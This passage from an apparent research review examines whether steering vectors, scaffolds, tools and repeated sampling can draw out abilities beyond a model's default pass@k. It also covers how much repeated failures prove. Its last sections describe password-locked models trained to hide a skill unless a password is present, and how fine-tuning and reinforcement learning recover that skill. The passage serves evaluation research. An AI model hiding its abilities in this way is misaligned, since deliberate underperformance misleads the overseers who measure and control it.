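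The reasoning model also processes each problem and responds to the base model's work as it develops. So, as with borrowed tokens, this isn't strictly elicitation on a fixed model. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors used occasionally can't carry enough information to produce the right answers, but a count of the bits shows that they could carry enough. A choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, and a 500-token answer with 6% of its tokens steered contains 30 such choices, for a total of up to 117 bits. A short numerical answer needs several times fewer. Nothing suggests that the method encodes answers this way, but the reasoning model's choices may well contain hints about the particular problem.

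Repeated sampling could also match some of these scores. A beta distribution fitted to Yue and colleagues' default figures for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 suggests that about ten attempts in their set-up would reach the steered model's 75.7%. This estimate is rough because the prompts and graders differ, but ten attempts is far below any practical limit on sampling.

### Vectors that work in one model and not its base

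In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to produce backtracking, in which a model stops and tries another approach. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked each backtrack in its answers. The researchers ran both models on these answers. For each model, they averaged the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the answers as a whole.

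The two resulting vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would give 1). Either vector made the distilled model backtrack much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model at any strength tested. The base model evidently represents something that the distilled model uses to trigger backtracking, but the base model doesn't use it for that purpose.

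Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost none of the accuracy gap for this same pair of models, so results from two different methods indicate that distillation added something these vectors couldn't bring out. But Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and a base model might backtrack without using those words. They tested only this pair, and a trained vector might succeed where a difference of averages failed. More backtracking also isn't necessarily better, since inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made Qwen3-4B-Base solve fewer problems.

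### Changing the cache once

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that intervenes once, before the model starts to answer, whereas most steering methods intervene at every token. For each token it reads, a transformer stores a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Cache steering adds vectors to the stored keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt, at every layer. The vectors come from comparing prompts whose worked examples include reasoning with prompts whose examples give only the answers.

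The effects on accuracy are small and mixed. With random sampling, cache steering raised average accuracy in 14 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but five of the six models got slightly worse on GSM8K. With greedy decoding, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning beat cache steering on GSM8K for four of the six models. The researchers drew five answers per question, so they could have calculated pass@5, but they report averages.

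### What strong steering costs

Every method so far has a strength setting, which could be turned up to look for hidden abilities. Raj measured how much this reduces general performance in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors pushed the models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusing requests. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense within a fixed limit, then tested that strength on new questions.

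With a budget of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. On new questions, only nine of the other 24 choices still had the intended effect and stayed within the budget. With a budget of three points, 40 of 55 choices met both conditions.

Steering also harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the strengths chosen for the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. This figure is uncertain because each test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and the damage was closely related to strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82. These vectors weren't meant to improve reasoning, and vectors trained for that purpose may do less harm. But a failure at high strength could simply mean that the steering has damaged the model.

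An average can also hide opposite effects on different questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors for a range of behaviours and found that 29% to 43% of samples moved opposite to the intended direction. If a vector for mathematics behaved like this, it could raise pass@1 while making a third of the problems harder, and pass@k at large k might then stay flat or fall. With a verifier, steering only half of the attempts limits this risk, because it guarantees at least the unsteered model's pass@(k/2).

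### Steered and unsteered models with several attempts

The test that would settle the matter is a pair of pass@k curves for the same weights, with and without steering, up to a large k. Published comparisons mostly stop far short of that:

| Study | What it compares with and without steering | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues | Mean accuracy over 8 samples | Very low default scores |
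| *Small Vectors, Big Effects* | Pass@1, or mean accuracy over 32 samples | Much of the last-layer gain comes from one word |
| Venhoff and colleagues | One greedy answer | A second model guides the steering |
| Belitsky and colleagues | One greedy answer, or mean accuracy over 5 samples | Small effects |

These results can show that steering helps a model succeed on new problems, but they can't show whether the unsteered model would do as well with more attempts. For several of them, pass@8 or pass@32 could be calculated without further sampling, from the 8 or 32 samples behind each mean.

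A few studies report pass@k for k greater than 1. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* reports that removing the steering vector from four small models lowered their pass@8 by 1.7 to 4.7 points. But the weights and the vector were trained together, so the models weren't trained to run without it. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that redistributing a model's activations, without any training, raised pass@3 on MATH500 and AIME 2024.

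Other methods steer attempts to differ from one another. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) pushes a model's activations into dissimilar regions at each token. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) computes a set of vectors for several answers the model writes in parallel. Each answer's vector depends on the others, so the attempts aren't independent, and coverage could rise even if no single attempt became more likely to succeed.

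Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested "Wait" and borrowed tokens, provide the most informative comparison in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They steered Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason at length. On 200 practice problems, they found points between reasoning steps where the model was uncertain how to continue, and had it generate 32 possible next steps at each. A language model judged which steps made progress, and the researchers built a collection of vectors from the differences in activations between good and bad steps. On new problems, the program detects similar points of uncertainty and adds a randomly chosen vector from the part of the collection that best matches the situation. The weights stay fixed, and no second model is used on these problems.

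| Model and benchmark | Default, one attempt | Steered, one attempt | Default, four attempts | Steered, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, OlympiadBench | 64.1% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.8% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mean of six benchmarks | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, mean of six benchmarks | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 79.8% |

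Steering's average lead roughly doubles between one attempt and four. If steering only reduced the number of attempts the model needed, its lead would usually be largest at k = 1. One likely reason the lead grows is that each attempt receives different vectors, so the model tries more approaches, as it does when a researcher divides the attempts among several prompts. More varied sampling explains part of the gain. Raising the temperature only at uncertain tokens brought Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@4 to 64.3%, more than a third of the way from the default result to the steered one. The default runs also used a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which may have limited their coverage.

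Four attempts per problem are too few to show how the pass@k curves continue at larger k. By the same beta-distribution estimate as before, Qwen3-1.7B would need about eight default attempts to match four steered ones on OlympiadBench, and about 40 on AIME 2025, though the AIME figure depends on only 30 problems. Both numbers of attempts are practical to run. A default run with a few hundred attempts per problem would show whether steering's lead disappears as these estimates predict.

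## Can scaffolds and tools go beyond pass@k?

A steering vector acts within a single answer, but a scaffold can spend dozens or thousands of model calls on one. It is therefore fairer to compare a scaffold with pass@k than with one default attempt. Whether pass@k also limits the scaffold depends on what the program does between calls:

| What the scaffold does | What it adds | Does default pass@k limit it? |
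|---|---|---|
| Picks one of k finished answers | A choice among them | Yes |
| Checks each step and retries the wrong ones | A verdict on every step | No |
| Shows the model the errors in its last attempt | Test results | No |
| Keeps notes or a log between calls | A record of earlier work | No |
| Calls tools | Search results, computed values | No |

The selection bound applies only when the submitted answer is one of the k default answers. It does not limit a coding agent that picks the best of five programs and then repairs it using an error message.

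### Twenty steps at 50% each

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Even 10,000 whole attempts would have only about a 1% chance of including a success.

Now add a program that checks each step perfectly and gives the model up to ten tries at it. A step fails only if all ten tries fail, which happens once in 1,024 cases. The chance of getting through all 20 steps is

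(1 − 1/1,024)²⁰ ≈ 98%.

This takes about 40 step attempts on average and at most 200, which is the same amount of work as ten whole attempts. Matching its success rate would take about 4.1 million whole attempts.

The success rate of each step now limits what the scaffold can do. If nineteen steps stay at 50% but the model gets the last one right only 1% of the time, ten tries at that step succeed 9.6% of the time, so the scaffold can solve the whole problem at most 9.6% of the time. If the model never gets a step right, the scaffold can't solve the problem at all.

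The check also adds information. A verdict on a step that is right half the time carries one bit, so 40 verdicts carry 40 bits. Whole attempts almost always fail, so ten verdicts on them carry a total of about 0.0002 bits. Both programs use a perfect verifier, but checking each step shows where an attempt went wrong.

### Repeated mistakes and faulty checks

The 98% depends on every retry having an independent 50% chance of success. A model could also average 50% by always getting half of all steps right and the other half wrong. Retrying would then not help, and the chance of solving a 20-step problem would still be one in a million. The solution sketches in the PlanSearch experiment were close to this case, since programs written from the same sketch tended to all pass or all fail.

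The check must also be very accurate. With the same ten tries per step, the chance of success falls quickly as the check accepts more wrong steps:

| Wrong steps the check accepts | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 2.6% |

Rejecting correct steps does less harm, because more tries can compensate. If the check rejects half of the correct steps but accepts no incorrect ones, success drops to 31% with ten tries per step and recovers to 94% with twenty.

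### A million steps without an outside check

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, makes separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.

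Nothing outside the model checks the moves. Instead, the program draws answers for each move until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. It throws away answers that are longer than 750 tokens or break the required format, since these are wrong more often. If the model gives the right move with probability p and a single wrong move the rest of the time, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

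1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model gets each move right with probability p = 99.9%, a run without voting would get every move right about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ tries. By the formula, requiring a three-vote lead for each move raises the chance of an error-free run to about 99.9%. The actual run finished with no errors.

No practical number of runs without voting could match this. But at each step, voting only chooses among finished answers, so the selection bound still holds there.

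Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt and divided the task into moves themselves, so their result is about carrying out a plan rather than finding one. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but solving it wasn't the purpose of the test.

Voting is also a weaker check than the perfect one in the 20-step example. If the right answer and one wrong answer each come up half the time, more votes don't help. With a 60% success rate per step, reaching 98% on 20 steps would require a lead of 17 votes on each step and about 1,700 votes in total, compared with about 33 attempts in total with a perfect check.

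The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether errors are independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But over the full million moves, errors clustered. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher without the rule against long and badly formatted answers, and even with the rule, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

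### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied a simple scaffold that samples programs until one passes the available tests, then submits it. The study used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the much more thorough HumanEval+ tests to judge which programs were actually correct.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the more thorough tests more often. More sampling can't fix this, because it finds more programs that pass the original tests but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Even with unlimited sampling, several weaker models would be less accurate than GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, was with one attempt.

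They then set a penalty for submitting a wrong program. With realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number could be zero.

A short calculation shows where the small optimum comes from. On one problem, let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and b the chance that it is wrong and passes. If a right submission earns 1 and a wrong one costs c, up to K attempts earn on average

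(a − c·b)/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^K).

K affects the size of this amount but not its sign, so the best policy for any single problem is either to keep sampling until something passes or not to start. But a benchmark mixes both kinds of problem. For example, with an easy problem (a = 50%, b = 1%), a hard one (a = 1%, b = 5%) and a penalty of 1 for each wrong submission, the average reward peaks at 0.38 with four attempts. It then falls towards 0.15 as attempts continue, because nearly all the new submissions are wrong answers to the hard problem.

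The models in that study are old and the programs short, but the same difficulty appears in newer theory. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends Huang and colleagues' analysis of imperfect scores to programs that draw N answers and may submit k of them. It assumes each problem has one right answer, so C is 1 divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. As before, ε² is the average squared error of the scores.

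Best-of-N can still get worse as N grows, with a shortfall of order √(N·ε²/k). Majority voting can fail even when every score is exact, if several wrong answers are each more common than the right one. Their own method keeps only answers that appear often enough, then submits the k with the highest scores. Apart from the error in the right answer's score, its shortfall is of order √(C·ε²/k), and they prove that no method using only default samples and these scores can guarantee a shortfall of smaller order.

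Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%, so C = 100, and suppose ε² = 0.0001. Ignoring constant factors, the unavoidable shortfall is about 10% with one submission and 5% with four. With N = 10,000 and one submission, best-of-N could fail completely in the worst case, even though the right answer is almost certainly among the samples.

### One model in several scaffolds

The arithmetic shows that a scaffold can far exceed pass@k. Testing whether a particular scaffold does so requires matched compute and several default attempts, and few comparisons have both.

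*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. ReAct has the model alternate between thinking and acting in a single loop. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

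On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software bug, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. Noise may account for part of these gaps, since the highest of three noisy scores would exceed the lowest even if the scaffolds were equally good.

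ReAct also had different tools. It could browse web pages, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Part of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools.

Starace recorded compute but didn't match it. More compute doesn't always explain the gains, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheapest and most accurate on the harder questions when it used the scaffold that plans first. Each configuration had three attempts per question, but the reported scores are averages over attempts. Counting a question as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded would raise ReAct's score by more than 28 points if it succeeded half the time on every question, but wouldn't raise it at all if it failed the same questions every time.

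A 2026 experiment on optimisation tasks reported a larger relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a prompt for writing poems, using a limited number of scores from a judge whose preferences it didn't know. The final score roughly doubled at every budget when the model was told that near-perfect scores were possible and given suggestions for how to search, and a fresh agent took over whenever the current one tried to submit. Each fresh agent received a summary and all the earlier results.

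The limit on scores was the same with and without these changes, but the improved agents used more tokens. Default agents often stopped with much of a large budget unused. The experimenters ran each version several times and reported means, so the best of several default runs might have closed some of the gap. The prompt also included a useful fact that the default agent could only guess, which was that a near-perfect solution existed.

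### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two scaffolds, or harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

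The widely quoted scores from September 2026 are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. They come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is nearly as large at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
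| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The compute isn't matched, but the difference favours the Standard harness, which cost more at every setting. Extra spending therefore doesn't explain the gain.

Repeated attempts might explain some of it. ARC Prize's policy is to base each result on a single run, so nobody can calculate what the best of five Standard runs would have scored. The Standard scores may also vary a lot between runs. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning, which would be odd if both figures were precise.

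The percentages also depend on how many moves the model takes, so they aren't success rates. To score a level, the human move count is divided by the model's and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% for it. With repeated attempts, a model could therefore raise its score by finishing more levels or by finishing the same levels in fewer moves.

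OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows why the harness matters so much. It reports an earlier test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth.

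More attempts are a poor substitute for this kind of memory because every new run loses the same information. A player who forgets a rule has to rediscover it or guess correctly many times in a row. As in the 20-step example, the chance of getting through a long game by luck may be tiny even when each move is fairly easy.

It isn't obvious which harness should count as the default. OpenAI points out that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness arguably suppresses an ability the models normally show. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that treats every company's models alike. Whichever harness is the default, the weights are the same and neither harness supplies facts about the games, so a score under the Standard harness is a poor upper bound on what those weights can do.

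Mixing the two also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Five attempts with and without a log

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured repeated attempts by GPT-5.5 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model ran in a coding agent that could write files and run Python. In one version, the scaffold also recorded every board and move in a searchable log. In the other, the agent had to save anything it would need later. Both versions allowed 500 moves per game.

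Over five independent runs, the average score was 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, a lead of 17.2 points. The best of five runs with the log scored 60.1%. Fox and colleagues report that the lead widened as the number of runs grew. If so, the best of five without the log must have scored below about 43%. A single run with the log therefore scored, on average, about as high as the best of five without it, or higher.

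They suggest that the log increases the number of games the model can solve at all. The widening lead is some evidence for this, for the same reason as with steering. On one maze game, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. But five runs are far too few to show that the lead would hold over hundreds of runs.

The two agents may also have used different amounts of compute, even though they had the same limit on moves. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries.

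The log contains only what the game had already shown the agent. It preserves that information, and the tools make it usable. With the log and only a tool for reading files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. With the full set of tools, which also let the agent write and edit files, the score was 41.2%.

Fox and colleagues also tested attempts that build on one another. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times in a row in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run, with or without a log that carried over between attempts. The log improved the first attempt only modestly. After five attempts, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. These attempts aren't independent, so pass@k doesn't describe the experiment.

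### The model's ability or the system's

When a scaffold calls a tool, the scaffold's score may partly reflect something the model can't do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes between what is in the model, what the surrounding software provides, and the code the agent writes for itself. This distinction helps sort out the ways a tool can contribute to an answer.

A web search can supply a fact that is in neither the question nor the weights. If someone asks for yesterday's closing price of a share, a model without a search tool can only guess, but the same model with one can answer on the first attempt. The model still has to choose a good query and read the result correctly.

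A Python interpreter is different because its output follows entirely from the program and data it receives. If a model writes a correct program to multiply two long numbers, the interpreter adds reliable calculation but no knowledge of the problem. Writing the program is an ability of the model, while getting the product is an ability of the whole system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG scaffold, where the model wrote its own maze solver, then added separate programs for combat and for moving guards. The interpreter contained no rules for the game, so the model had to work them out. ARC Prize still describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

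Test results and error messages can reveal more of the answer than they seem to. A bare pass/fail result carries at most one bit, but a message that includes the expected output may reveal the whole answer to that test. If a scaffold can use the benchmark's own tests, a fair comparison must at least use the same tests to select among the default attempts, which gives them their full pass@k.

A scaffold can also contain its designers' own knowledge. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A default pass@k below 97.1% on the familiar game would be weak evidence about the model, because the harness may contain strategies for that game. Only the result on the unfamiliar game tests whether the harness elicits a general ability.

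A large gap between a model's score in a company's scaffold and its official score can combine several of these effects. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games inside its AVO agent, which stores earlier work and uses a supervisor to redirect the agent when it gets stuck. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for the model. NVIDIA warns that AVO's contribution can't be read from the difference, since the reasoning setting and the evaluation also differed. Neither result shows how Opus 5 would do on the public games with many default attempts.

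Testing different models in the same scaffold would help show how much of a score comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. If a much weaker model scored nearly as well, most of the score would be due to the scaffold. A rough comparison suggests that this isn't the case for harnesses that retain reasoning. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on a separate set at every effort level. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but a gap that large probably also reflects a difference between the models.

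## How much does it prove that no sample succeeded?

On the hardest problems, default sampling often produces no successes. Observing 512 failures in a row limits how high the default success rate is likely to be, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model can solve the problem in other configurations.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

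p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 512 attempts the limit is 0.58%. The last column of this table multiplies the limit by 100, for a configuration that makes correct answers up to 100 times as likely:

| Failed attempts | Limit on the default success rate | Limit on the elicited success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | none |
| 128 | 2.3% | none |
| 512 | 0.58% | 58% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 29% |
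| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

So after 512 failures, such a configuration could still succeed more than half the time. It would take about 30,000 failures to lower the limit on its success rate to 1%. For a new prompt, nobody knows the factor in advance, so no number of failures is enough to set such a limit.

The same 512 failures also barely distinguish a rare ability from a practically absent one. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have a 60% chance of failing all 512, and a model that succeeds once in a million would have a 99.95% chance. But if elicitation makes correct answers 100 times as likely, the first model's success rate rises to 10% and the second's to only 0.01%.

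The limit also assumes that someone picked the problem before sampling. Out of 100 problems with a success rate of 0.58% each, the model would fail all 512 attempts on about five by chance. A benchmark that collects problems because the model failed them, as *MATH-Beyond* does, is likely to include some that the model can solve but failed by chance. If someone picks 20 problems beforehand and the model fails all 512 attempts at each, pooling the 10,240 failures puts an upper limit of about 0.03% on the average success rate. Pooling isn't valid if the 20 problems were selected after sampling for having no successes.

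### Predicting the result of more attempts

Sampling 30,000 times per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers often extrapolate from fewer attempts. The extrapolation depends on how difficulty varies across the problems, especially those with no successes yet.

Suppose a model easily solves 60 of 100 problems and fails 100 attempts at each of the others. Making 10,000 attempts per problem would raise coverage to about 95% if the model's success rate on each of those 40 is one in 5,000, but would leave it at about 60% if the rate is one in ten million. Even at one in 5,000, the first 4,000 attempts at the hard problems would all fail 45% of the time, so the two rates can easily produce identical data.

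*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to extrapolate pass@k. It used existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on competition mathematics, programming and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where an attempt succeeds if the model complies. Each method was given at most 10,000 attempts in total, spread over 100 to 200 problems, and was used to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000.

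The most common method, log-log regression, plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line. If pass@10 is 20% and pass@100 is 40%, the line predicts 80% at k = 1,000 and 160% at k = 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues found that the method often predicted rates above 100%.

Part of the problem is that ordinary regression treats the points on the curve as independent and equally precise. They all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some are much more precise than others. The slope can also change beyond the measured range. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at k = 1 to 17% at k = 10, and a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts 0.5% at k = 1,000. The true share there is 5.1%, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the total.

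Their own method models the problems' success rates instead of the curve. It assumes that the success rate p follows a beta distribution across problems, with density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and finds the α and β that make the observed success counts most probable. This is a beta-binomial model, because the success count for a problem with a known p follows a binomial distribution. The predicted pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution.

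At large k, the unsolved share in this model shrinks like k^(−α). With α = 1, making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth of the unsolved problems still unsolved, but with α = 0.2 it leaves 63%. A smaller α means more problems have success rates close to zero, and the prediction depends most on information about those problems.

To get that information, Kazdan and colleagues always sample next from the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. In the example with 40 hard problems and 60 easy ones, splitting 10,000 attempts evenly gives each problem 100. If the easy problems need about five attempts each to produce a success, the new rule leaves about 240 for each hard one. Kazdan and colleagues also derive the ideal split for a simpler estimator, assuming the true success rates are known. It gives the most attempts to problems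 with a success rate near 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for predicting pass@1,000, and none to problems with no chance of success.

Their predictions came closest to the measured values across the models and datasets. They couldn't isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on the real data, so its contribution is less clear. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

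The fitted distribution can also sharpen the estimate for a single unsolved problem. After n failures, the expected success rate is α/(α + β + n). With α = 0.2, β = 1 and 512 failures, this is 0.04%, about a fifteenth of the 95% limit. This estimate is reasonable only if the problem resembles the others. Some problems may have a success rate of exactly zero, for example because the answer key is wrong or top-p sampling removes every correct answer, and a beta distribution does not include a separate group for them. Even a good fit predicts only the results of more attempts in the same configuration, not the effect of a new one.

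### Two, three or five solved conjectures

Long agent runs are usually sampled only a few times, and the budget for each attempt also matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, so lucky guesses didn't count. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

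A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved a third in the same run, but it cost $405. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the program calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which accidentally let it spend up to about $570. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the third solution once they knew the real cost.

They also made less systematic attempts, with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures. The table counts its successes by how much each one cost:

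| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Costing up to $100 | Up to $200 | Up to $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of $100 per attempt, Astra would probably have looked unreliable on No. 74 and unable to solve No. 126, but with $300 it solved both every time. This comparison is approximate because the agent could check its remaining budget and might have worked differently with less.

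Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. For any one conjecture, this is weak evidence that Astra can't solve it, because three failures only put the 95% upper limit on Astra's success rate at 63%. If Astra's true success rate on No. 548 is one in three, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time, and the conjecture would then have been listed as unsolved.

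All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The number of attempts, the budgets and the agent settings all changed, so the rise from two solutions to five doesn't show which change mattered. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, suggests measuring the effects of budget and number of attempts more systematically.

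The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. That count includes solutions by anyone, so it doesn't measure what Astra could do. But it means that by then someone had settled at least 12 of the conjectures on which Astra had failed.

### Models with a known hidden ability

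Nobody knows what Astra could prove in a better configuration, so its failures can't show how often a search misses an ability that is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models for which they did know. For their programming task, they proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model to do the task well.
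2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to attempt the same task.
3. They trained the DeepSeek model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and Pythia's answers when it didn't.

If the training works, the locked model performs about as well as Pythia when the password is absent and about as well as the strong model when it is present. The weights are the same in both cases, so the locked model is a trained version of the mathematical example with a key phrase.

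Greenblatt and colleagues scored one greedy answer per problem and didn't measure pass@k. But the locked model imitates a weak model's answers, so many default samples would presumably show mainly what the weak model can do.

They then tried to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, while a full program shows much more about the kind of answer required.

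The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from Llama-7B, which is mediocre at these tasks, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below its own performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap.

When Greenblatt and colleagues used different passwords for different kinds of problem, training on one kind usually unlocked the others, though less consistently on MMLU. Demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked weren't very effective.

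### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

Without demonstrations, a model can still be trained on its own successes, using a verifier to identify them. In the main version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining errors in code.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well on mathematics when the password lock made the model imitate Pythia-1B, because Pythia solves so few of the problems. Another lock made the model produce tokens from a fixed random distribution, and reinforcement learning didn't recover the ability in that case. The model could still do the task when given the password, but its answers without the password included no successes to learn from.

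A failed RL run therefore adds little to a long run of failed samples, because both can have the same cause.

### One demonstration in an auditing game

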